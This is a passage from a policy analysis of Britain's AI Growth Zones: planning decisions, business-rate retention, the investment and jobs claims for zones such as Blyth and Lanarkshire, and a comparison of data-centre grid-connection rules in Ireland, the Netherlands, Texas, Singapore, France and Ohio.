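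Other councils have refused, and those cases took far longer. Three Rivers, also in Hertfordshire, rejected a data centre on green belt land at Abbots Langley in January 2024. That July the new Labour government took over the appeal, along with one for a site at Iver in Buckinghamshire. Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved Abbots Langley in May 2025, about 16 months after the council's refusal, and Iver in July 2025.

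Foxglove and the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged the Iver permission in court, and in early 2026 the government conceded that it should be quashed. Ministers had decided that the project needed no environmental impact assessment, partly because of measures to limit its effect on the climate, but had not made those measures binding. A year and a half after ministers took over the case, the developer had no permission it could rely on. A full assessment at the start would probably have been quicker.

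This handful of cases suggests that an uncontested application takes a few months and a contested one takes one to two years, though campaigners and newspapers pay most attention to the contested ones. Grid connections usually take longer, and DSIT calls them "the single biggest blocker" for the zones.

A developer can also seek permission while waiting for power. Under the queue's deadlines, a developer due to connect in 2033 needs permission only about two and a half years before then. If it applied in 2027, it could be refused, win an appeal and still have time to spare. If it were due to connect in 2029, the same refusal could delay opening, because a large data centre takes about two years to build. Planning support is therefore most useful to data centres due to connect by 2030 and to any project that moves up the queue. It would also be more useful if Ofgem's proposed fee goes ahead,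 because a developer refused permission could then lose its deposit.

Planning also slows data centres indirectly, because new power lines and substations need consent. DSIT hopes a faster national process will help with this infrastructure. That could bring forward more data centres than quicker decisions on the buildings themselves would.

### The money for planning and host areas

DSIT announced three sums in the same paper, and they are easy to confuse.

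| Money | Who receives it | For what | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.5 million in total | A national team of planning experts, and English councils through grants | Assessing AI data centre applications | Announced; DSIT gave no payment dates |
| Up to an initial £5 million per zone | Local schemes in all five zones | Helping firms adopt AI, research and start-ups | Announced; DSIT gave no payment dates |
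| £5 million to £10 million per site each year | English councils with a growth zone | Any local public service | Planned from April 2027; regulations apparently not yet made |

The £4.5 million pays for deciding planning applications, not for compensating people who live near data centres. Councils often lack staff who understand cooling systems or grid connections, and a central team can reuse what it learns from one case in the next. But the sum is small. Split equally among the 206 data centres of 100 MW or more in the grid queue, some of which are outside England, it would come to about £22,000 each.

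The £5 million has a narrow purpose. A council could use it to help local companies adopt AI, but apparently not to repair a road damaged by construction lorries. It is also unclear whether a zone with several sites would get more than £5 million, because DSIT offered the money for each zone, while the statement to UK Parliament on the same day promised it "per site". Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that promising the money does not establish how much benefit it will add, or for whom. It cites a review that found mixed evidence on whether earlier enterprise zones, which offered tax breaks for business, helped local residents into work or out of poverty.

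O'Malley, in *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?*, considers the business rates more significant. The figures support this view, since one finished site could bring a council as much in a year as the adoption fund offers a zone in total. English local government normally keeps half of its business rates and passes the rest to central government, according to the UK government's *Explanatory note for authorities with increased business rates retention arrangements* (2026). In a growth zone, councils would keep all of the growth in business rates for 25 years, unless the area already has a similar arrangement.

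DSIT's wording suggests that the £5 million to £10 million is the whole increase in rates from a site. Councils would have kept half of that anyway, so the policy itself would add £2.5 million to £5 million a year. Under the ordinary system, the government also periodically resets councils' shares and redistributes the growth according to need. A council in a retention zone would be protected from this for 25 years and could borrow against the income, a benefit that may be as valuable as the extra money.

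If the 25 years run from April 2027 and a site opens in 2030, the council would collect £110 million to £220 million in rates over 22 years. In Northumberland, which has about 325,000 residents, £5 million to £10 million a year is £15 to £31 per resident. The promised electricity discount could be worth £47 million a year to the owner of a 500 MW site in the North East, roughly five to nine times as much as the council would collect in rates.

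Places can also be offered this kind of deal without accepting a data centre. Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026* reports that Leeds may keep 100% of the growth in its city centre for 25 years, subject to a business case, and that the government has discussed similar zones with several mayors, including the North East's. If the North East could have had the same terms without a data centre, they are not much of a reward for hosting one.

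DSIT also did not say how councils would share the money. In Oxfordshire, where the Culham zone is located, a district council decides planning applications, while the county council is responsible for roads and social care.

### Who pays for the local gain

The Sovereign AI Leadership taskforce, an industry group that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco, wants councils that host data centres to keep more of the business rates. Foxglove's Donald Campbell objects that the companies "would not pay a penny more" and that national services such as healthcare could bear the cost. EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, adds that the taskforce had not calculated the cost to central government.

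Campbell is right that retention moves existing tax around. Whether the rest of the country loses depends on where the data centre would otherwise have gone. If it would have been built abroad, the Treasury loses nothing, because there would have been no rates to share. If it would have come to England anyway, the host council's extra money comes out of other public spending. The taskforce also proposed contributions from developers, which would be new money and would be linked to the size of each project, and the covenant's Local Benefit Plans would require something similar from strategic sites.

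The rates are also a poor way to win permission for a particular development, because national planning guidance tells councils not to base a decision on how much money a development could raise for them. The promise of the rates can legitimately make a council keener to apply for zone status, but councillors are supposed to judge each planning application on its merits.

### Who should decide

Supporters of letting the minister decide argue that councillors answer to the people who would live beside a data centre, while most of those who benefit live elsewhere. Each council might reasonably refuse, leaving the country with too few data centres. Britain decides large power stations and railways nationally for the same reason.

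This argument depends on there being a real national need and on the site being important to meeting it. One council's refusal does less harm to a national data centre programme than to a railway, because a railway has to cross particular districts, while a data centre could go in many places. The case for overriding a council is stronger where the site has spare grid capacity that few others have, as in some growth zones, and weaker where a developer chose the site because the land was available.

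Opponents argue that residents are losing their say in planning decisions. Foxglove objects that the Wapseys Wood developer can sidestep local democracy with a project that would use 300 MW of fossil-fuel power. In September 2026, Central Bedfordshire Council lost the power to make the final decision on a £9.5 billion data centre at Stewartby, where residents feared for local wildlife (Hutchinson, 2026, *Fears for local wildlife as £9.5bn Stewartby data centre bypasses local council*). MPs had been told in June that local people did not feel sufficiently heard, according to The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects*. The countryside charity CPRE calls for a pause on data centres in *What are data centres, and why are we asking for a pause*.

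Residents can still take part in the minister's process, and inspectors must consider what they say. But they can no longer vote out the people who make the decision, and they lose the early consultation in which they could most easily have changed the plans.

Some in the industry also see a danger in moving too fast. The taskforce warned that ministers had about a year to build public support before opposition spread, and noted that organised opponents had stopped American projects that already had permits. Its members have an interest in asking for public money to win that support, but Iver is a British example of the same risk.

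Some councils also lose control over planning decisions without getting the promised business rates, which go only to councils with a growth zone. The data centres at Wapseys Wood and Dartford and in Norfolk are all outside one. Their councils no longer decide whether to approve them and, under present policy, would keep only the ordinary share of the rates. Letting every host council keep all the rates, as the taskforce suggests, would correct this, but the Treasury would then give up revenue from many data centres that would have been built anyway.

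## Has zone status brought investment that would not have come anyway?

Retained business rates and cheaper electricity are worth their cost only if zone status changes what developers do. Zone status could attract data centres that would have gone abroad, speed up those already planned, or move them to places where the grid has spare capacity. There is little sign so far that it has done any of these. The largest campus in the programme had outline planning permission six months before its zone existed, and the best-known investor in the same zone has paused its plans. The most likely exception is in Lanarkshire, where a public guarantee helped a developer borrow.

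### The five zones in late 2026

| Zone | Named | Main developers | Planning and building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | January 2025 | None at first; the site belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority | No progress in Dods's review |
| North East: Blyth | September 2025 | QTS, owned by Blackstone | Outline permission for ten halls in March 2025 and detailed permission for two in December 2025; groundworks began in October 2025 |
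| North East: Cobalt Park | September 2025 | Nscale, with OpenAI as the expected customer | About 35 MW already there; OpenAI paused its plans in April 2026 |
| North Wales: Anglesey and Gwynedd | 13 November 2025 | None in DSIT's statement | No progress in Dods's review |
| South Wales, including Bridgend | November 2025 | Vantage, in Bridgend | A first customer has committed to taking capacity |
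| Lanarkshire | 29 January 2026 | DataVita | Loan of about £300 million for two data centres; planning application for another |

DSIT's November 2025 paper gave no planned capacity or connection date for any individual zone. North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* gives 2028 as the opening date for the Blyth campus, which is the nearest thing to a public connection date for that site.

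In its review of delivery, Dods Political Intelligence mentions an August 2026 analysis of planning data that found patchy activity across the zones. The programme is young and large data centres take years to plan, but Culham has been a zone for almost two years and is not among the places where Dods found projects making progress.

Lanarkshire has the clearest link between the programme and funding for a developer. DSIT said in November 2025 that the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, would look to support projects in the zones. The fund has since guaranteed £202 million of DataVita's borrowing, which allowed the company to borrow about £300 million, according to Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita secures £300m backing for North Lanarkshire data centre projects*. The guarantee leaves private lenders with only about a third of the risk. DataVita will expand one data centre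 and build a second. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall* reports that the company has applied for planning permission for another.

Lenders who needed a guarantee would probably not have lent as much, or as cheaply, without it. But the fund could also back a data centre outside a zone, so the guarantee may have mattered more than zone status. The loan is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion the government expects for Lanarkshire, and the power supply for the rest is in dispute. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation in July 2026 found that those behind the development had misrepresented plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site.

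### The North East: permission first, zone second

The Blyth campus is at Cambois, on the site of a power station that closed in 2001. Britishvolt, a start-up, planned a £3.8 billion car battery factory there and promised 3,000 jobs, but it collapsed in January 2023 and made around 250 people redundant. An Australian company agreed to buy the business but failed to pay in full. In 2024 the receivers sold the site to the American investment firm Blackstone (Corner, 2026, *Is Blyth’s data centre another false dawn?*). Blackstone's data centre company, QTS, plans to build up to ten data halls there at a cost of £10 billion.

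Northumberland County Council granted outline permission in March 2025. Outline permission settles whether a developer may build and leaves details such as building design for later approval. UKTN's *Northumberland Council approves plans for £10bn data centre* (2025) noted at the time that Culham was the only named growth zone. The government did not announce the North East zone until September, when it said the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion.

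The reply to a freedom of information request showed that nobody had committed that £20 billion. Officials had calculated what someone would have to spend to use all the power available at the site. This method can show how much a site could hold, but not whether anyone wants to build there.

The North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone prospectus* gives a larger figure of up to £30 billion in private investment. The extra £10 billion is probably the QTS campus, which already had permission. If so, none of the total was both new and committed, because the other £20 billion was the estimate.

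EuropeanPowell concludes that the zone "renamed an existing project and attached a headline number to it". That is fair for Blyth, where the ten data centres with permission in March 2025 are the ten halls of the QTS campus. It is less fair for Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle, because the announcement included it in Stargate UK, a new network of AI computing sites that OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Nscale were to set up.

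However, OpenAI had promised very little. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, it said only that it would "explore offtake" of (consider renting) up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and potentially 31,000 over time. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 8,000 chips would draw 16 MW and 31,000 about 62 MW. Even the larger number, spread over several sites, would use only an eighth of the capacity of the smallest normal growth zone.

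In April 2026 OpenAI put its Stargate UK project on hold until the "right conditions" allowed long-term investment (The National, *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs*, 2026). The company blamed energy costs and regulation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found that nobody had applied for planning permission to add data centre capacity at Cobalt Park and no construction was under way.

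Observers disagreed about why OpenAI paused its North East data centre plans. Bill McCluggage, a former government deputy head of technology, thought the company's concerns were real but also pointed to its planned stock market listing, the shortage of advanced chips and the chance to press ministers for more support. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to cite regulation when the rest of Europe has similar rules. A combined authority spokesperson said the pause reflected national problems with energy prices and regulation, not the region's strengths, according to Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions*.

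The authority has a point, because the promised electricity discount had not started, and it would have been too small to make much difference to the comparison with American prices. OpenAI's pause shows that zone status and promises were not enough to keep this investor. It is weaker evidence of how investors would respond to the full package.

### What the £100 billion counts

DSIT made its largest claim in two versions on 13 November 2025. The policy paper said that the measures would cut electricity bills and the wait for power, "unlocking up to £100 billion of additional investment". The statement to Parliament said that they "have the potential to unlock" up to £100 billion "in private investment". Only the policy paper, by using the word "additional", implies that the money would not have come otherwise. Neither document gives a period, a list of projects or a method.

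Ofgem's average data centre cost of £9.5 million per megawatt gives a rough check on DSIT's £100 billion total. At that rate, five zones of 500 MW each would cost about £24 billion, and £100 billion would pay for about 10.5 GW, well above the 6 GW of AI data centres that the government wants by 2030. Either DSIT counted investment far into the 2030s, or it included chips, which can cost more than the buildings. Companies replace chips every few years, so a total that includes them would be larger the longer the period DSIT counted.

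According to the same statement, the government had secured over £70 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in the previous 12 months. This figure covers the whole country, not only the zones. It cannot be a result of the package, because most of those 12 months had passed before the package existed. Adding it to the £100 billion could count some investment twice, since the two figures may overlap.

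By January 2026 the government was reporting £28.2 billion of prospective investment across all five zones, according to Dods. The combined authority claims more than that for the North East alone. The government's figure could be a total of announced projects, since £10 billion for Blyth, £10 billion for South Wales and £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire add up to it exactly. It could also be the £8.2 billion for Lanarkshire plus the £20 billion estimate for the North East, which DSIT calculated from the size of a power supply. Either way, £28.2 billion is a better guide to the programme than £100 billion, because it is close to what five zones of the minimum size would cost. It is still a forecast, and at least the £10 billion for Blyth predates the zones.

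### How many of the jobs are permanent

DSIT said that the package would create more than 10,000 jobs. The claims for individual zones add up to more than that.

| Zone | Jobs claimed | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| North East | 5,000 | The developer |
| South Wales | 5,000 | Scaled from the Blyth campus |
| North Wales | 3,450 | Oxford Economics, a consultancy |
| Lanarkshire | 3,400 | Scaled down from the North East figure |
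| Total | 16,850 | |

The government's total in January 2026 was more than 15,000 jobs. Three of the four estimates go back to one company's forecast for one site. The forecast is older than the zone, since the government promised over 4,000 jobs at Blyth in a September 2024 press release. Ministers told the MP Chi Onwurah that this number came from Northumberland County Council, and the council then told the campaign group Foxglove that it came from QTS. Even if QTS's forecast is right, the number of jobs at one campus is a poor guide to the number at another with different buildings and suppliers.

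The job figures for Blyth also combine very different kinds of work. A minister said that the campus would create 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, which leaves 400 permanent jobs, or about 40 for each hall. According to EuropeanPowell, the combined authority described the permanent jobs as site services, shift management, mechanical and electrical work, security and administration. BBC News' *First phase of data centre works given go-ahead* reported in December 2025 that councillors had heard the campus could also indirectly support up to 2,700 jobs in related technology industries. The three groups add up to 4,300, which is probably how the government arrived at "over 4,000".

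On that breakdown, about 9% of the jobs are permanent jobs on the site. If the same share applied to the 13,400 jobs claimed for the North East, South Wales and Lanarkshire, about 1,250 would be permanent jobs at data centres. This is a rough guide, but DSIT based those claims on the same source, so its breakdown should be as reliable for these areas as its total.

The 1,200 construction jobs could still matter a lot to the area, since building should continue until 2035. If 1,200 is the average over ten years, construction would provide 12,000 years of work, as much as the permanent staff would provide in 30 years. If it is the peak, the total would be much smaller. The indirect jobs are the hardest to assess. When the government was asked to divide the forecasts into construction, permanent and indirect work, it replied that it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs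 would be or where. Some of the 2,700 could be at software companies in London.

The claim of 5,000 jobs invites comparison with Britishvolt's earlier plan for a battery factory on the site. The £3.8 billion factory was to employ 3,000 people, roughly 20 times as many permanent jobs per pound as the data centre. But it never opened, and Blackstone is much better placed to pay for what it plans. The main purpose of the zones is computing capacity, and 400 permanent jobs would be welcome in a town the size of Blyth.

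### How to tell whether a zone made a difference

The government's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, calls an effect additional if it results from the policy. To find the additional investment in a growth zone, an evaluator would have to make two deductions:

additional investment = investment in the zone − what would have come anyway − what moved from elsewhere in the country

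Suppose developers spend £10 billion in a zone. If £6 billion of that would have come without zone status, and another £1 billion would otherwise have been spent in Slough, the status has added £3 billion to UK investment. Investment announcements give only the £10 billion total.

When officials choose promising places for zones, much of the investment that follows may be investment that would have come anyway. Since 2017, the United States has offered tax breaks for investment in Opportunity Zones, which are poorer neighbourhoods selected by state governors. *CRE Development Potential and the Selection of Opportunity Zones* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2026) tracked individual commercial building projects through each phase and found that governors had favoured neighbourhoods where developers were already planning to build. Construction then grew faster in the zones than elsewhere,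 but about two-thirds of the difference came from this choice of places and would have appeared without the tax breaks.

British growth zones are vulnerable to the same problem, probably more so. Their entry conditions on land, power and planning make sense for a government that wants quick results, but they select the projects most likely to go ahead without help.

The second deduction is for activity that moves from elsewhere, which has been a persistent problem with special zones in Britain. In 2019 the think tank Centre for Cities estimated that at least a third of the jobs in the enterprise zones set up in England from 2012 had come from elsewhere. When the government introduced freeports, which offer tax and customs advantages, the Office for Budget Responsibility expected them mainly to move economic activity rather than increase it. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's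 review of enterprise zones, which Dods cites, found limited evidence that surrounding areas benefited.

These findings apply only partly to data centres. A small firm can move a few miles to save tax, but the owner of a 500 MW data centre may be choosing between Britain, Norway and Texas, so a zone is more likely to attract investment from abroad. But a zone with priority for scarce grid capacity could displace another project even if no firm moves. The policy is also meant to shift some projects within Britain, since this can reduce constraint costs, but those shifts are not additional investment.

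A fair evaluation would compare the zones with similar sites that applied and failed, or that never applied. North Lincolnshire and Teesside are possible starting points. In August 2026, North Lincolnshire's council reported progress on AI projects while still arguing for zone status (Lepone, 2026, *North Lincolnshire reveals progress in AI growth*). Teesside is not in any of the five zones, but National Grid plans a large substation there to support data centres. The substation is expected by the end of 2029, with an initial capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 1,440 MW (Woollacott, 2026, *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*). If the substation and the Blyth campus, the North East's main site, both keep to their timetables, Teesside will have a very large power supply without zone status only about a year after Blyth opens.

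Microsoft's withdrawal from Nscale's data centre in Loughton, Essex, also outside the zones, suggests that zone status might help. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the site's grid power had slipped to the 2030s, though Nscale says it remains committed to the £2 billion project. Earlier power, which the government promises the zones, might have saved the deal. But Nscale also lost OpenAI, at least for a time, at a site inside a zone. Four cases are too few to show whether zone status brings extra investment, especially since the places that talk to reporters about their progress are not a random sample.

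### The government's answer: speed

DSIT can reply that critics are applying the wrong test, since it told Parliament that the programme would "accelerate the delivery of large-scale AI data centres by removing barriers to construction". North East Combined Authority's *AI Growth Zone* page similarly describes the zone as building "on existing momentum" at Cobalt Park and Blyth. If the aim is speed, it makes sense to choose a campus that already has permission, because ministers could help most with projects that have land and consent but not enough power.

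This is a good answer to the criticism that the zone only renamed an existing project, but it implies that the programme should be bringing dates forward. Place North East's *Plans in for first phase of Cambois Data Centre Campus* sets out the timetable that QTS published for Blyth in July 2025, two months before the zone, which can serve as a baseline.

| Step at Blyth | Timetable in July 2025 | Later reports |
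|---|---|---|
| Start of site preparation | End of 2025 | October 2025 |
| Start of the first buildings | Early 2026 | Foundations planned for spring 2026 |
| First phase complete | About 2029 | First opening in 2028, by the combined authority's account |
| Whole campus complete | 2035 | 2035 |

The groundworks started slightly early, but the council had approved them in August 2025, before the zone existed. An opening in 2028 fits the old timetable, since one hall can open before the first phase is finished. In 2026 QTS applied to prepare the rest of the site, including the ground for the third and fourth halls, and Place North East's *Plans in for next stage of £10bn Cambois data centre* still gives 2035 as the final date. So the project did not visibly speed up in the zone's first year.

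This case does not show whether the policy as a whole works. No zone has legal priority in the grid queue, the electricity discount has not begun, and QTS's first two halls may have had all the power they needed. The North East has so far received only the zone name, a taskforce and a government account manager. The later halls would be a better test, because grid priority could affect them if ministers ever use it.

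The argument that zones speed up projects also makes the investment claims harder to defend. If a £10 billion campus that would have opened in 2031 opens in 2028 instead, the country gains three more years of its use, and the taxes and wages from them, but the developer would have spent the £10 billion anyway. The government therefore cannot count most of the £10 billion at Blyth both as planned investment that the zone accelerated and as part of the up to £100 billion of additional investment claimed for the zones.

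DSIT gave its delivery unit the job of finishing each zone "to time and scope", so officials presumably have a timetable for every site. Dods noted that after DSIT's break-up the government had not said publicly which department now ran the unit. That department could publish each zone's expected connection and opening dates beside those it had before designation. The public would learn more from this than from another investment total.

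## How other countries decide which data centres connect, and where

Grid operators in places such as Ireland and Texas have more requests from data centres than they can connect, and several governments set their connection rules before Britain did. The rules differ on who gets scarce capacity first, what data centres must provide in return, and how they are steered to suitable locations. Britain's plan to favour strategic projects has parallels in Singapore and France. Britain requires less in return than Ireland does, and its regional electricity discount has no close equivalent in Ireland, the Netherlands, Texas, France or Singapore.

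### Who gets scarce capacity first

In many parts of the Netherlands the grid is full, so network operators put new requests on a waiting list. Whoever applied first normally goes first, but some organisations can ask to move up, according to *Priority during power grid shortage*, guidance from the Dutch government agency RVO. The energy regulator, ACM, recognises three priority categories. The highest is for "congestion softeners", projects that immediately create room on the grid for others, as a well-placed battery might. The other two cover security, which includes hospitals and emergency services, and basic needs such as schools.

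ACM chose the categories by asking whether leaving an activity without power would seriously endanger national security, key public services or the functioning of Dutch society. The activity also had to serve a major public interest and have no realistic alternative in the European Union. Most commercial data centres would probably fail that last condition, because a Dutch company can rent computing in Germany. A British data centre might pass a similar test if it kept computing available for the health service, but not if it rented everything to foreign customers.

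ACM had to rewrite its 2024 priority rules after trade associations challenged them and a Dutch tribunal overturned them in March 2025. According to ACM, the tribunal accepted that the regulator could set priorities but wanted it to assess and justify more carefully who received them. British ministers would be in a stronger position because they would have an Act of Parliament behind them. But they have not yet defined a strategic data centre, and a developer who loses capacity to one could ask a court to review the reasons for the decision.

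Denmark is moving data centres to the back of its queue (Alexander). Singapore gives them a separate allocation and makes them compete for it. It has little land and few ways to generate clean power, and it stopped approving new data centres for about four years. The first award after that halt was 80 MW in 2023 (Caillavet, 2025, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*). A second competition opened on 1 December 2025.

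Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) and its media and technology regulator judge the proposals on three grounds, which EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out:

- **Strategic value:** how the site would strengthen Singapore as a hub for AI and its digital links with other countries.
- **Economic contribution:** the investment itself, plus research, training and help for local companies.
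- **Sustainability:** a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.25 or better, efficient computers, and at least half the power from approved green sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls.

The two agencies received more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 they provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The contest took less than nine months. Its first two criteria reward investment and fit with national plans, as does the scoring used by Britain's Connections Accelerator Service. But Singapore sets a minimum environmental standard and compares rival bids in an open round, while a British project needs a department or mayor to sponsor it.

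Even after a quick award, a data centre can take years to open. DayOne, a winner of the first round, planned to open the first phase of a 20 MW data centre in 2026, about three years after the award (News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*). Singapore's awards are also much smaller than the UK's growth zones, with the four 2026 awards together coming to 40% of the capacity of the smallest normal zone.

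Texas has far more capacity to allocate and a much longer queue. Utility Dive reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, is tracking over 438 GW of requests from large users, nearly 90% of it for data centres. This is about five times Texas's peak demand of 85 GW, reached in August 2023. Britain's demand queue is a little under three times its winter peak.

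ERCOT used to study each large request separately. Suppose ten developers each want 300 MW in an area with room for 1,000 MW. Any one would fit, but together they need 3,000 MW, so engineers must redo their studies whenever a project signs up or drops out. Under a new process called Batch Zero, ERCOT studies eligible projects of 75 MW or more together, across the whole system. To be eligible, a project must meet tests of maturity and commitment, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). ERCOT does not rank projects by their value to the public.

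The Texas regulator approved the process in June 2026, and ERCOT was due to notify the first group of developers in August. San Antonio Express-News (2026) reports that applications for the next batch open in summer 2027, so a developer who just missed the first could lose about a year. NESO's next window will have the same drawback, because batches save engineers work but make latecomers wait.

France still connects projects largely in the order they apply. Its transmission operator, RTE, says this rule must change so that the most mature projects can connect quickly, according to *Enseignements du BP2025 sur le SDDR* (2026), a paper on RTE's long-term grid plan. RTE has asked for views on ranking projects by type of user, or by how much each would contribute financially in a given zone. UFE, the French electricity industry association, opposes ranking by type because it wants neutral access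 to the grid. It would allow exceptions for France's fast track for very large sites and for a limited number of essential services. British critics of letting ministers choose which projects get priority have made much the same argument, though UFE accepts the fast track, which benefits the biggest data centres.

### What a data centre must give in return

Ireland places the most demands on data centres seeking a connection. In November 2021 its Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told network operators to connect a data centre only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium was not appropriate, but the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The effective ban applied around Dublin and lasted until December 2025, when the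 CRU began allowing new connections for developers who bring their own power supply (Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*).

Data centres' share of Irish electricity rose by about half during those four years, presumably because sites with existing agreements kept filling up. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports projections that data centres will account for about 35% of demand by 2035. A halt on new connections therefore works slowly when operators already hold a lot of unused capacity. Britain would have the same problem with a halt, because developers already hold agreements for about 73 GW.

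Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) dates the new Irish rules to 12 December 2025. For a data centre with a connection of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, which is roughly 10 MW, Arthur Cox's *New Connection Policy for Data Centres in Ireland* (2025) describes these obligations:

1. The developer must provide generation or storage to match the site's maximum draw. It can build this at the site or close by on the network, or pay another company to provide it.
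2. The plant must be able to run on demand and must sell into the electricity market that Ireland shares with Northern Ireland.
3. The data centre cannot ramp up to full power until that plant is ready. If the plant then proves unreliable, the network operator will reduce the amount of power the data centre can draw.
4. Within six years of switching on, the data centre must match at least 80% of its annual electricity use with additional renewable power from the Republic of Ireland.

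Smaller data centres, down to about 1 MW, must also match their draw and meet the renewable target, but their generators can supply them directly.

The first obligation protects other customers on calm evenings, while the fourth reduces emissions over the year. A 100 MW data centre that uses 80 MW on average would need about 111 MW of gas turbines to meet the first obligation, if officials count the plant as 90% dependable. The site would use about 700,000 MWh a year, so the fourth obligation would require about 560,000 MWh of new renewable power. Supplying that would take about 210 MW of wind farms if they produced 30% of their maximum output on average. Developers can also count renewable capacity towards the first obligation, but only the part that the system can depend on.

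The rule sets an annual target, so a data centre can use gas power on a still day and make up for it with wind power on another. Three environmental groups have challenged the policy in the Irish High Court because it lets data centres rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). Lawyers for the CRU replied in November 2026 that the CRU had not breached climate law and that its main role was to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026).

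The gas network is a problem too. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, and warned that supplies could fall short in extreme cold (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026). Under one plan, data centres would get cheaper gas if they accepted interruptions, but three weeks later the CRU told a parliamentary committee that it had ruled out reduced prices (Ní Aodha, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*, 2026). Paul Murphy, a left-wing member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that an interrupted data centre would probably switch to diesel, which is dirtier than gas. Ofgem should take that warning seriously if it considers compulsory power cuts for data centres with diesel generators.

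American states mostly require financial commitments. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved special terms for data centres above 25 MW served by the utility AEP Ohio. These data centres must sign 12-year contracts, pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request and pay steep penalties if they leave early, according to The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026). A customer who asked for 100 MW and used 40 MW would therefore pay for 85 MW, so the terms penalise developers who overstate their needs as well as those whose projects fail. A British developer would get Ofgem's proposed fee back once its connection went live, even if it then left much of the capacity unused.

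AEP Ohio's queue had reached 30 GW from 50 customers. By September 2025, two months after the decision, it was down to 13 GW at 36 sites, S&P Global reports. It has since fallen to 5.6 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Zach Miller of AEP Ohio credits the new terms with separating real projects from "tire kickers".

The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the tariff could drive investment to other states. Its own figures give some reason to doubt this. It says signed agreements could raise data centre demand in Ohio from about 0.6 GW to as much as 3.7 GW by 2030, a sixfold increase under the terms it opposes. Some serious developers may still have left, since nobody knows how much of the missing 24 GW went to a neighbouring utility.

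Texas passed its law on large electricity users, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. The regulator must set connection standards for sites above 75 MW and limit "stranded infrastructure costs", the cost of lines built for customers who never arrive (Foley & Lardner, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*). It published draft rules on 12 March 2026 (Boldt, 2026, in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). An unofficial tracker, LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, listed no adoption order by June.

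Under the draft, the developer of a 300 MW data centre would pay $300,000 for studies, put up $15 million as security and pay a $15 million connection fee, which it would get back in stages over five years of operation. The total is about £23 million. At the lowest fee in Ofgem's range, the same site would need a guarantee of £71 million, three times as much.

Texas also rewards users that need less from the grid. The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) describes separate routes for those that generate their own power or can reduce their demand. A data centre needs approval to pair with an existing power station, because other customers could lose that station's output. A rule published by the Texas Secretary of State gives ERCOT 120 days to study such a deal and the regulator another 60 to decide. Senate Bill 6 also lets ERCOT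 make large new users cut their demand in an emergency, which Ofgem is only considering.

Britain's demands are lighter than Ireland's or Singapore's. HM Treasury expects data centres to support clean power and security of supply, but the covenant doesn't require them to build a set amount of generation or use a set share of renewable power. Its efficiency standard, the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use, is 1.3, which is easier to meet than Singapore's 1.25. A site drawing 500 MW would have about 385 MW for its computers under the British standard and 400 MW under Singapore's.

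### How governments steer data centres to a place

Since 2024 the Dutch government has banned the largest data centres, those covering more than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 MW, everywhere except parts of two northern municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland. A 500 MW growth zone is about seven times the 70 MW threshold. Developers in the permitted areas may still have to join the waiting list for a grid connection.

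In Ireland, the network operators have the final say on whether to connect a data centre, and they must consider whether its site is in a congested part of the grid. The CRU named greater Dublin as a place under significant pressure and said that rapid growth could also cause problems in Cork, Limerick, Galway and Waterford, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). These four are the country's largest cities after Dublin. Operators must publish regular updates on where the grid has spare capacity, so that developers can avoid wasted applications.

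The CRU admits that a connection policy is a poor substitute for planning. In the longer term, it wants the state to lead and to plan targets and infrastructure together, because the industry could add 5.8 GW of demand. Energy UK has the same worry about Britain.

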